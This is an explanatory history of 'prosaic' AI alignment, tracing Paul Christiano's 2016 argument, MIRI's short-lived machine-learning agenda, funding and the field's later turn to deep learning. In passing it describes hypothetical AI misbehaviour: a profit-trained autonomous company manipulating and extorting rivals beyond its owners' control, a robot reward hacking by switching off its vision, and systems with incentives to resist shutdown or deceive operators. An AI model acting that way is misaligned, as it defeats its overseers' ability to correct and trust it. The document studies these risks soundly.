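# Why AI alignment research turned slowly toward deep learning: the accounts of early prosaic alignment advocates

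## What was prosaic AI alignment, and what did it oppose in 2016?

Prosaic AI alignment is research on how to align advanced AI built with roughly existing methods. The American computer scientist Paul Christiano named it in a blog post of 19 November 2016, in which he argued that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Few alignment researchers followed him at first, and he and other early advocates have since offered explanations for the delay.

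AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what the people it works for want. An aligned system may still make mistakes, and a highly competent system may pursue something nobody asked for. Early researchers worried most about the second case because they were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and the still more capable systems that might follow. In *AI alignment topics*, a note on research he hoped to see funded, Christiano defines alignment more broadly as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", and asks for work that moves alignment forward more than AI in general.

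Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, means training large neural networks on data. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually so that the program's outputs score better on some measure. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, and its builders may not know what they are. According to ACM Queue, the founding ideas date from the 1940s to the 1980s, and the later boom came from large digital datasets and fast graphics processors. By 2016 deep learning had produced striking results in image recognition and in games such as Go. The game-playing systems also used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a numerical reward more likely. Today's general-purpose chatbots did not exist yet, and it was an open question whether further work of this kind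 would ever lead to AGI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, was the main organization taking a theory-first approach to alignment, which holds that people should understand intelligence thoroughly before they work on particular AI systems. MIRI's best-known work, agent foundations, is mathematics about idealized agents such as the utility maximizer, which always picks the action with the highest expected value on a fixed scale of outcomes. No real machine behaves quite like that, but the idealization lets researchers state hard questions precisely, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) recalls that MIRI's Nate Soares described the work in 2015 as a search for what would remain unsolvable even in a far simpler version of the problem. Ngo worked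 at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI and now criticizes much of what the field did in those years.

In 2016, the year of Christiano's post, part of MIRI shared his guess about what advanced AI might look like, and the dispute was over what could be done about it. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk given that year at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, presented a research agenda that assumed AGI would come fairly soon and would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning. The agenda's stated goal was to learn how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out large, useful tasks.

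Christiano had worked in the theory-first camp himself. As Ngo recounts, he had been writing on LessWrong, a forum central to the alignment debate, since 2010. He was doing significant alignment research by 2013 and co-wrote several agent foundations papers. When he published the post, he had not yet finished his doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn. Filan (2021) says he graduated and went to OpenAI in 2017. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at the company until 2021, worked on the early development of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward the outputs that people prefer, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment to the foundation's board in September 2026. The other most important recollections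 here are those of Rohin Shah, who came to alignment as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of the field's research, and later joined DeepMind.

### The case for starting with prosaic AGI

Christiano called an AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behavior without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would still find out which approach worked, fill in details of design and training, and collect experimental data. He claimed that none of this would change the alignment problem much. Having the system in front of them might let researchers work several times faster, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing the answer.

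He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power do surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. He thought that someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of possibilities. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level systems within 10 to 20 years, between 2026 and 2036.

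Christiano's estimate was modest enough that a reader in 2016 who thought deep learning would most likely fall short of AGI could have accepted it without changing her mind. His argument needed only a large enough chance of deep learning reaching AGI to be worth planning for.

The danger he described starts with an ordinary use of reinforcement learning. Suppose that shareholders set up a decentralized autonomous organization, a company run by software, and train the software to maximize profit. A strong enough system might sell cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also influence government policy, or extort and manipulate its rivals. Things may go well while existing law can govern such companies and the shareholders control the hardware and the reward signal. Once the companies are too powerful for their owners and the police to control, nobody has a ready method for making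 the software represent what the shareholders actually want, because human wishes, unlike profit, are not easy to calculate and reward.

People could respond by tightly restricting such systems. Christiano thought this would be precarious, because anyone who skimped on the restrictions would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very powerful systems might overtake an honest majority. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons. He guessed that humanity would probably cope, but he regarded the remaining risk as far too high. None of the existing alignment proposals was developed enough to code, whereas one could already write code for a learning system that might become superhuman with enough computing power. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) said he wanted aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work". If researchers failed, he wrote, developers would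 have an incentive to skimp, unaligned AI would gain influence, and society would face a legal and political problem whose difficulty depended on how close the researchers had come to succeeding.

One reason to prioritize prosaic AGI, even at a probability of little more than one in ten, is that whatever AGI people eventually build is likely to use many of the same techniques, so the difficulties those techniques cause will need solving anyway. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later, because an early arrival leaves fewer hours in total and the first hours achieve the most. He thought prosaic AGI much more probable if AI arrived early.

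Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within 15 years, and the chance of its being prosaic is 30% if it comes early and 5% if it comes late. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 12.5%. If early cases count ten times as much, they weigh 3.0 and the late ones 0.7, for a total of 3.7. The prosaic cases weigh 0.9 + 0.035, or 0.935, so prosaic AGI accounts for about a quarter of what is at stake, twice its raw probability. This conclusion depends heavily on the factor of ten, which Christiano offered as a guess from simple heuristics.

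### Waiting, and giving up

The post answers two kinds of doubter. The first says that nobody can do meaningful work before knowing what powerful AI will look like, or that the field can wait until then. Christiano replied that anyone who finds prosaic AGI plausible may already know what it will look like, since by definition it involves no surprises about the nature of intelligence. If researchers were helpless in 2016, he argued, they would be nearly as helpless on the day the system was finished, which was itself a reason to start. The proposals then in circulation depended only weakly on unknown details such as the network's architecture or the exact training tricks. Finding one approach that worked under any setting of those details would already be a large advance.

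This is a good answer to someone who accepts the premise, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that AGI will need a conceptual breakthrough. Another weakness is that proposals nobody can yet turn into code will seem insensitive to engineering details partly because they are still vague. Christiano allowed that the details might become critical later, but he thought it premature to be pessimistic about that before anybody had a first plausible approach.

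The second doubter, a type Christiano associated especially with MIRI, thinks that aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible and that people will be in deep trouble if they build AGI before they understand intelligence far better. Christiano replied that nobody should hold this view with confidence. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, much as showing that a computer system is secure requires ruling out every possible attack, and he thought no existing argument came near that standard.

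He also argued that the work would be worthwhile even if the pessimists were right. If researchers found strong evidence that aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible, everyone would know that researchers could not catch up quickly once it existed, and that only coordination among developers could prevent catastrophe. He suspected that AI researchers would not seriously consider a different path or seriously discuss coordination without such evidence. But a string of failed proposals is poor evidence that no proposal can work, as Christiano's own remark about ruling out every solution implies, so the research might well end with neither a method nor a convincing reason to stop.

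Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of success. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary of a later interview, describes MIRI's standard as a guarantee that nobody ever creates unaligned intelligences. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. People who hold these different standards can disagree about whether the same proposal is feasible. Christiano also thought that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible, which inclined him to expect safety problems might be fairly easy.

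### Where the first researcher should go

Christiano supported his answer to the first doubter by putting a limit on how much it would help to know AGI's design in advance. Even if each possible design called for a completely different approach to alignment, he wrote, knowing the design would speed up the work by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that there are three candidate designs, A, B and C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A researcher who knows nothing more does best to work on A. Her year of work has a 50% chance of being relevant, so it is worth half a useful year on average. If she knew the true design, it would be worth a whole year, so foreknowledge doubles her expected output. With three candidates, the most likely one always has a probability of at least one in three, so foreknowledge can at most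 triple her expected output. That is why it mattered to Christiano that the details most likely to be critical were large architectural choices, of which there are few.

In the comment thread under a later copy of the post, a reader asked whether the formula should use the *least* likely possibility. The reader was thinking of a group that divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities, so that ten researchers would split five, three and two. If C turns out to be the true design, the group can move from two people on the right problem to ten, a fivefold gain, which is 1 ÷ 0.2. The reply was that the formula concerns the first unit of effort, which goes to the likeliest possibility, though somebody who bets this way and is unlucky may achieve radically less than she would have with foreknowledge. The reader accepted this for a single person but held that a group should cover each of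 the likelier approaches to reduce the risk, and the next commenter agreed.

The two plans compare as follows for ten researchers, counting how many of them end up having worked on the right problem.

| Plan | If A (50%) | If B (30%) | If C (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten on A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Five, three and two | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.8 |

If every researcher adds as much as the last, the concentrated plan does better on average but has an even chance of wasting all the work. If each additional researcher adds less than the one before, spreading people out does better. For example, if progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, concentration scores about 1.58 and spreading about 1.92. Christiano's guess about early arrival assumes diminishing returns, so his premises favor spreading once the field has more than a handful of researchers.

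The arithmetic was about details inside prosaic AGI, and it takes an extra step to apply it to the choice between prosaic AGI and other routes. "Start with the likeliest" supports Christiano's choice only if no other route is likelier, which an estimate of "more than 10%" does not establish. He could still argue that people could already describe the prosaic route. He thought that working with a concrete model was among the best ways to make progress, even for people certain that at least one big conceptual change lay ahead. Dividing effort in proportion to likelihood does not require prosaic AGI to be the likeliest route. A field that did this and gave prosaic AGI a 10% chance would still have put about a tenth of its people on the problem. Doubt about whether AGI would be prosaic can therefore explain a small effort in 2016. Explaining almost no effort also requires a belief that the work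 was hopeless or impossible to begin, or a cause unrelated to the merits.

### The missing option, and the name

Ngo agrees that events have borne out the prediction of prosaic AGI, but he objects to how the post divides up the choices. He thinks that both MIRI and Christiano treated an understanding of intelligence as valuable mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. He argues that Christiano's framework implicitly excludes the possibility that developers build a neural network without understanding intelligence and researchers then use a theory of intelligence to align it. Ngo has a stake in the argument because he favors agent foundations for this purpose. He traces the error to a picture in which people first build an AGI and then align it. In practice they apply alignment techniques throughout training, so a system might have an ordinary architecture and owe its good behavior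 to a new theory.

No single sentence in the post rules this out. Christiano defined prosaic AGI by what its builders need to know, set its alignment as the target, and welcomed any plausible approach. In his funding note, he expected the money to go either to topics outside the usual machine learning paradigms or to researchers with unusual backgrounds. Ngo's claim about the effect of the framing is better supported. The only people in the post who want a deeper understanding of intelligence are those who think prosaic alignment is infeasible, and Christiano presents their view as an objection. A reader could easily conclude that theory was for people who doubted prosaic alignment.

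*Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a forum question posted some years later, assumed that most existing approaches, such as MIRI's, were irrelevant to prosaic AGI. One commenter described an alternative, which was to work out what it means for an AI to fulfill human values in terms that fit the architecture and training of a prosaic system. The commenter guessed that perhaps 30% of those who thought the problem solvable saw it this way, and that most of the rest followed Christiano in hoping to avoid having to understand human values at all.

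The framing did not stop others from working between the camps. MIRI's 2016 agenda for machine learning was an early example. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared ways of making AI safe under the current machine learning paradigm, including Christiano's. Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI, and he thanked Christiano and Shah for their comments alongside MIRI's own theorists.

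Another part of Ngo's reading fits 2016 less well. He describes Christiano as steering between two strategies in which people would build AGI themselves: MIRI's, and the one behind the later scaling of language models at OpenAI, where some researchers argued that safety work needed more capable models to study. That argument resembles the first doubter's, but Christiano did not name the first doubter, and OpenAI's large language models came after the post. In November 2016, he was answering the view that people should wait.

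Ngo's objection to the name is the easiest to confirm. Christiano meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but the phrase can just as naturally mean a prosaic kind of alignment work, and Ngo calls it "an extremely poor choice of terminology". AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* shifts from one meaning to the other in a single paragraph, starting with Christiano's assumption about how AGI will come about and moving to research that is "relatively concrete and empirical" and tries out techniques on existing systems. That assumption does not imply empirical research, since one can also do theory about neural networks. Christiano (2018) republished the post in *Iterated Amplification*, a series on his own proposal for supervising AI, and placed it in the section that states the problem, before any method.

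Someone who recalls that colleagues dismissed prosaic alignment could mean either that they doubted AGI would come from deep learning, or that they accepted it might but saw no value in experiments on the weak systems of the time. The two readings give different explanations for the delay.

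## How many researchers took it up between 2016 and 2022?

There does not seem to be a reliable count of alignment researchers by approach for these years, so the claim that few took up prosaic alignment has to rest on what particular groups did and wrote at the time. The claim holds best for MIRI, which tried the approach in 2016 and cut it back in 2017. It holds less well for the alignment forums, where by 2021 one researcher had complained that MIRI's pessimism got more weight than its small following deserved. University groups did both prosaic and other alignment work. At Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, which worked mainly on deep learning, the published safety work dealt with learning systems from early on.

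### Two agendas that came before the post

By the time Christiano published his post in November 2016, two groups had already proposed research on making machine learning systems safe. In June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five problems that they thought researchers could start experimenting on immediately. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, John Schulman at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. The sixth author was Christiano, then at Berkeley.

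The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the designer has specified the wrong goal, the robot may cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase to clean faster, or engage in reward hacking, such as switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess. A third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the goal is right but people can't check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep lost cellphones, but it can't ask about every object. The last two problems concern learning. A robot that explores freely might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and one that learned its habits in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

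"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested ways to attack each problem. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalize the robot for changing its surroundings. The simplest version measures how much the room differs from its starting state, but a robot trained this way would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That fails when doing nothing is harmful, as it is for a robot in the middle of carrying a heavy box.

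Whether this counts as prosaic alignment depends on the definition. Christiano's term concerns AGI, whereas Amodei and colleagues set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. A researcher could work on all five problems without any opinion about AGI. The paper shows that researchers at two leading companies wanted safety work on the systems they were already building, but it isn't evidence that six people shared Christiano's view of the future.

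MIRI's agenda, which assumed an AGI built with something like deep learning, fits the definition much better. Jessica Taylor announced it on 4 May 2016, more than six months before Christiano's post. MIRI (2016) explained that its staff took up the question because recent progress in the field had suggested that fairly simple methods could be very general. Taylor credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas and thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussions. The two agendas came from overlapping groups, so adding up the names on both would count some people twice.

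In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced the full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers proposed eight areas of research. The examples below come mostly from the May announcement.

| Research area | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training data leave a case undecided, and ask | A classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days queries a picture of one in sunshine |
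| Robust human imitation | Imitate people doing complex tasks | A system answers questions as a person would, including in ways a checker can't easily verify |
| Informed oversight | Help a person judge the system's work | A system that writes a story also reports whether it copied any of it |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue goals about the world, not about sensor readings | A robot puts a strawberry in the room without tricking the camera |
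| Conservative concepts | Produce new examples of a thing and avoid odd cases | A system makes burritos of ordinary size |
| Impact measures | Reach a goal with few side effects | A system builds a house without tearing down the neighbors' for materials |
| Mild optimization | Stop once the goal is well enough achieved | A system works within a limit on its total effort |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove reasons to seek resources or deceive operators | A system has no incentive to prevent its own shutdown |

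Taylor and colleagues regarded their first area as essentially the same technical challenge as the robot that moves from the office to the factory. But they chose broader and less explored topics than the Google Brain group, and they set a higher standard for solutions, which had to keep working for systems far more capable than any that existed. They had in mind guarantees such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period. In 2016, a researcher could train a neural network in a simulated room to test a penalty for side effects, but no experiment could provide such a guarantee.

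MIRI put a substantial part of its staff on the work. In May, Taylor said that half the team (Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and herself) would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. In August, MIRI (2016) named five people who would work on the machine learning agenda and at least six who would work on older topics, while Soares and Yudkowsky divided their time between research and writing. Five out of thirteen is nearly two-fifths, far more than the tenth that prosaic AGI would have received if staff had been split in proportion to Christiano's minimum estimate.

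### How MIRI's agenda ended

MIRI's leaders became more inclined to expect something like prosaic AGI during the following year. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. The program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance, which suggested that fewer breakthroughs were needed for existing methods to reach human ability in other areas. The staff therefore put more probability on scenarios where AGI resembled the machine learning of the time.

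That ought to have strengthened the case for the new agenda, but the same update reported poor progress in its first months. Each year MIRI rated its progress in several areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and compared the ratings with its earlier predictions. It classed most of the machine learning work under error tolerance and value specification. For 2016 it had predicted a 3 in both, but it gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification. Its work on reasoning under logical uncertainty, a central part of agent foundations, scored 5, as predicted. Work on how an agent can trust a more capable successor scored 4 against a prediction of 1. For 2017, Soares expected only a 1 in each of the two machine learning categories.

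In these ratings, MIRI judged its own work by the largest single result in each area, which favors a mature line of research over one less than eight months old. Still, its leaders had these ratings when they decided where to assign people next.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (November 2018) reports that the organization reduced its focus on the agenda in 2017 because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers doing that work had left on good terms for other projects, and their departure was the largest single reason spending differed from the budget. The review leaves open whether MIRI's declining interest led to their departure or resulted from it.

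*2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, a survey of work from 2017 for people deciding where to donate, concluded from MIRI's papers that most of its output was still agent foundations, despite its announced turn to machine learning. The reviewer, an outside observer, had thought the turn a mistake when MIRI announced it, doubted that it had ever gone very far, and was sorry that Taylor had left. Publications can lag behind a change in what people are doing, but the turn had produced little that donors could see.

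In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, a MIRI representative said the organization was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms that had a firmer theoretical basis than machine learning. Christiano's post had associated MIRI with a similar pessimism. The reasons MIRI gave at the time did not include a belief that deep learning would fail to reach AGI, and its staff had just moved toward thinking it would succeed.

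### Research that nobody outside could count

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes the projects that MIRI pursued in place of its machine learning agenda. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers during training, so that systems would be transparent and easier to align from the start. The projects involved a lot of programming, and MIRI wanted to hire engineers, but this hands-on work was not a turn toward prosaic alignment. Soares wrote that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. He expected an AGI built on principles like those of current systems to be too opaque to align, even if researchers made major progress on making such systems more robust.

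MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. It had been moving in this direction since early 2017, and by November 2018 its policy was "nondisclosed-by-default", under which results stayed inside the organization unless somebody decided to release them. Soares's reasons were that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, that writing for outsiders took time, and that researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about what others might do with an idea. He accepted that the policy would make it harder to recruit, get outside feedback and raise money.

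Because of this policy, a count of published papers from 2018 onward leaves out much of MIRI's work and makes theory-first research look smaller than it was. Three years later, a participant in a forum discussion could say only that the hidden projects involved programmers who used Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded people.

The 2018 update also shows that MIRI already considered itself unusual. Nate Soares, its director, remarked that most people in the field looked at MIRI's staff "kind of funny" when the staff were excited about logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He thought that most research motivated by AGI safety aimed partly at winning over other researchers, and he wanted MIRI to work directly on the central problems. He named Christiano, by then at OpenAI, as a top researcher outside MIRI who was doing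 so. Soares therefore did not dismiss prosaic alignment, at least as Christiano pursued it.

### Papers, universities and grants

The best-known survey of the following period is Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. It links to more than 300 articles, chosen from about 500, and arranges them by topics such as robustness, learning human values, and supervising systems more capable than people. Neither figure can be converted into a count of prosaic alignment researchers. Shah deliberately left authors and organizations out of the text, and he found safety work hard to sort into clusters.

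His review underrepresents work both inside and outside deep learning. He barely touched on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, or on adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that fool a system, because he had not been following those fields closely. Researchers in both fields worked largely on deep learning, so a count based on the review would miss many of them. He also gave decision theory, a large part of MIRI's public work, only one sentence in his summary, explaining that he had not followed it very much. The review does show that a good deal of work had been published by 2019 on iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for supervising capable AI, and on debate, in which two copies of a system argue before a human judge.

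Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, collected research on the safety of highly transformative AI so that donors could compare organizations. It is hard to turn a comparison of organizations into one of approaches, since MIRI alone had two agendas in 2016 and a single author could contribute to both. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues analyzed the alignment literature and found five clusters: theoretical work such as agent foundations, existing systems that act in an environment, existing tools such as language models, human preferences, and governance. The clusters don't show how many people worked in each, so theory didn't necessarily have a fifth of the field.

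The survey for donors gives some idea of university research in 2017. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Saunders and colleagues trained an algorithm to recognize catastrophic actions and used it to oversee a reinforcement learning system that was learning to play Atari games. They concluded that the method would not scale to harder problems. At Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the technical papers the reviewer discussed were about the mathematical foundations of decision theory. Both groups also worked on other risks and on policy. Two examples are too few to establish a ratio, but they suggest that university researchers did not all take the same approach.

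Grants to MIRI are easier to trace than grants to the whole field. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest early funder of AI safety research, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $1.25 million in 2017, the second payment being part of a three-year grant of $3.75 million. According to the survey for donors, Open Philanthropy made the three-year grant largely because one reviewer was impressed by MIRI's work on logical induction. The increase therefore rewarded theoretical work, although Open Philanthropy had described MIRI's original agenda as "highly theoretical" and knew that MIRI also had a machine learning agenda.

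MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. That was more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and it spent just under $2.1 million, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the end of its machine learning agenda. These figures don't show how Open Philanthropy divided its grants between approaches. Calculating the share for prosaic alignment would also require data on its grants to everyone else, sorted by what the recipients did with the money.

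### When the balance changed

The clearest statement that opinion had shifted comes from a 2021 forum discussion, in which an alignment researcher claimed that only MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and a core group there thought prosaic alignment was impossible. Every other researcher the commenter knew, including MIRI's Evan Hubinger, thought it was possible, though perhaps very hard. The commenter complained that discussions on the forum hid how one-sided the disagreement was, because MIRI had founded the field and its view had more credibility than its arguments deserved.

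This was the impression of someone who was openly frustrated and later asked readers to add "I feel like" before the judgments. The commenter's acquaintances were not a random sample. One reply pointed out that most machine learning researchers dismissed the alignment problem or expected to solve it easily, and that alignment researchers did not accept that majority view as an argument. Others said that Yudkowsky's position was being misstated. He thought people would almost certainly fail to align prosaic AI in time, not that no method could exist. More people may have expected failure than believed that aligning prosaic AI was impossible. Those who thought the problem had a solution were also not necessarily working on it.

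In the discussion, a MIRI employee agreed that the organization was not keen on most machine learning alignment work, and added that it used to put almost all its research effort into agent foundations and similar topics. This matches the documents for most years, but it leaves out the five people on the machine learning agenda in 2016.

The dated evidence suggests the change happened between 2017 and 2021, at different times in different places. MIRI moved away from prosaic alignment in 2017. Work on learning systems was growing elsewhere that year, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early and influential paper on learning from human preferences. By late 2018, Soares was saying that the rest of the field saw MIRI's interests as a curiosity, and by 2021 the forum's critics of prosaic alignment were defending a minority position.

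Later citations suggest the same. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four papers that its authors consider canonical for technical alignment, each with more than 1,000 citations. One is the 2017 paper on human preferences, and the other three are about making language models helpful, harmless or better at following instructions. The authors chose them partly by their own judgment and were interested in human values, so they would probably have left out agent foundations anyway. But those three papers all date from 2021 and 2022, when researchers had language models general enough to practice on.

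By 2026, some of this research no longer needed a person at each step. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents, each running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on the same known fault in another model. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier methods, proposed a fix, wrote it up, trained the faulty model within a fixed budget and submitted it to a separate evaluator. Such experiments depend on the assumptions that Christiano had to argue for in 2016. They also make a head count harder to define than it was when MIRI could list its researchers by name.

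Technical research is no longer MIRI's main activity, a change described in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. One reader welcomed the change and agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment fast enough, but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and public outreach.

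## What does Paul Christiano say held the approach back?

In interviews from 2018 to 2021, Christiano mostly explained why particular groups disagreed with him. Some researchers doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI, MIRI thought that nobody could align an AGI built with those methods, and most machine learning researchers saw little point in planning so far ahead. He thought the first two views were very hard to hold with confidence, but he presented them as disagreements about evidence. He less often looked for causes in the field's history. In 2018 he traced some common mistakes among effective altruists to the people who had first raised the subject, and in 2021 he attributed part of a change in the field's outlook to newcomers.

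### Theory, experiments and theory again

In an interview of almost four hours with 80,000 Hours (2018), a nonprofit that gives career advice, Christiano explained how he came to work on alignment. He started by asking what could change the course of civilization over the very long run. One answer was extinction, and another was a lasting change in whose values shape the world, which he thought would most likely happen as people handed decisions to AI systems with different goals. He then looked in detail at the techniques used to build AI and became convinced that there was a real difficulty. He didn't describe this as a break with the agent foundations papers he had co-written.

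Christiano's views were still changing when he published the 2016 post. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that they had changed a great deal every year around 2014, a little around 2016, and less since then.

At OpenAI he wrote code and ran experiments, and tried to work out what capabilities researchers would need in five, ten or twenty years to build aligned AI. He also sat on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that studied whether a group of people could solve a hard task by splitting it up so that nobody saw the whole. His proposal, iterated amplification, depends on that working. The experiments used people because they were the only available systems with broad, flexible reasoning, so much of the practical work on his proposal needed no neural networks.

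After leaving OpenAI in 2021, Christiano went back mainly to theory at the Alignment Research Center. That December, he told Filan that he spent most of his time thinking about particular approaches to alignment and identifying the building blocks each would need. His theory was now about networks trained by gradient descent rather than idealized agents. He expected these networks to be fragmented, without a tidy set of beliefs and desires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him later, said that the center was also working with the big AI companies to identify when their models would become too unsafe to keep scaling.

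Christiano changed his method twice but kept the same subject after 2016, so his career doesn't fit a story in which experimenters eventually replaced theorists who resisted deep learning.

### Three kinds of skeptic in 2018

By 2018 Christiano was describing the assumption behind his research in terms of a black box that AI developers hand to an alignment researcher. The box takes inputs and produces outputs, somebody scores the outputs, and the box adjusts itself to score better. The researcher has to get good behavior out of it and mostly doesn't need to know its architecture. Even if a machine learning researcher found a future system very different from those of 2018, the alignment methods would carry over unchanged.

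The first skeptics he mentioned thought that no such box would get far enough to matter. His main argument against them was that evolution had produced human intelligence by a similar process of trial and selection, so existing techniques would work with enough computing power. A naive comparison with evolution suggested that machine learning experiments would need to grow by about 20 orders of magnitude. He expected faster computers, more money and methods more efficient than evolution to close part of that gap.

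How far the field still had to go was a matter of judgment. Christiano thought it plausible that existing systems were about as sophisticated as insects. He pointed out that one person might see an insect's brain as already reasonably large on a scale from nothing to human, and conclude that the field had come a substantial part of the way. Another might conclude that the field had barely begun, because insects show almost none of the interesting features of human reasoning. They would agree about what the systems could do but disagree about how to extrapolate. Christiano did not blame anyone for taking the second view, but he thought nobody had a convincing case for being very confident in it.

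Such skeptics could also say that alignment work on the wrong techniques is wasted. Wiblin asked whether methods developed years earlier would suit the systems of the day, and Christiano considered a researcher in the 1960s who had tried to align expert systems. These programs, which combine a large set of rules with stored facts, later fell out of favor. Christiano said he wouldn't feel bad about that work, because expert systems raise many of the same philosophical difficulties as later systems, and a field that solved a series of concrete problems would get useful practice. If AI took another fifty years to arrive, the details of such early work wouldn't matter much. He accepted that some effort would be wasted in order to have the right research ready when it was needed.

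The second objection was that prosaic AGI might well arrive but nobody would be able to align it. MIRI's researchers were its strongest proponents. Christiano thought it more likely than not, though not overwhelmingly likely, that somebody could align it.

The third group was most of the machine learning field, including many safety researchers who had trained in it. They were the people most familiar with the technology, and they thought nobody would know how a powerful system worked until somebody built it, so designing an alignment scheme in advance wasn't very productive. Christiano called a version of this view "not a crazy perspective". The view left very few people writing complete proposals meant to keep working as AI became more capable. He could name iterated amplification and the debate proposal he had co-written at OpenAI, and he said a few other groups were trying. The people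 at MIRI were the most interested in such a plan, but they thought it hopeless to look for one in prosaic AI.

This shortage did not extend to all safety research on deep learning. In the same interview, Christiano estimated that the share of machine learning researchers studying how an adversary could make a system fail had more than doubled, though it was still small.

### Founder effects, and friction with machine learning

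Wiblin also asked what effective altruists were getting wrong about AI. Christiano replied that the community was subject to founder effects, having taken much of its outlook from MIRI and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were probably the first to discuss the issue seriously. As a result, many effective altruists pictured an AI as a system given an explicit goal, so that alignment meant choosing the right one. Christiano preferred to think about systems that help people understand and correct them, which he thought was closer to what a machine learning researcher would naturally picture. He added that MIRI itself didn't make this mistake. He also thought that effective altruists overestimated how likely AI was to bring a sudden concentration of power.

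This is the closest he came in 2018 to blaming the way the field began. It could help explain the delay, since someone who thinks the problem is choosing a goal has little reason to study how training shapes a network. But Christiano didn't draw that conclusion. He said the picture was acceptable for some purposes and that most alignment problems show up in it too. He was also talking about effective altruists in general, most of whom were not alignment researchers.

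Christiano described a different kind of friction with machine learning researchers. He thought almost all of them accepted that getting AI to do what people want takes some work, but many expected ordinary AI research to take care of it. The suggestion that they would fail to do their jobs offended some, and plenty disliked the word "safety". Outside money and public interest had made some defensive, because they worried that badly informed people would push for policies that made no sense. Christiano thought some of these concerns were reasonable and advised people in the alignment community to be respectful. He also said few researchers prioritized asking how AI could go well over getting something impressive to work as soon as possible.

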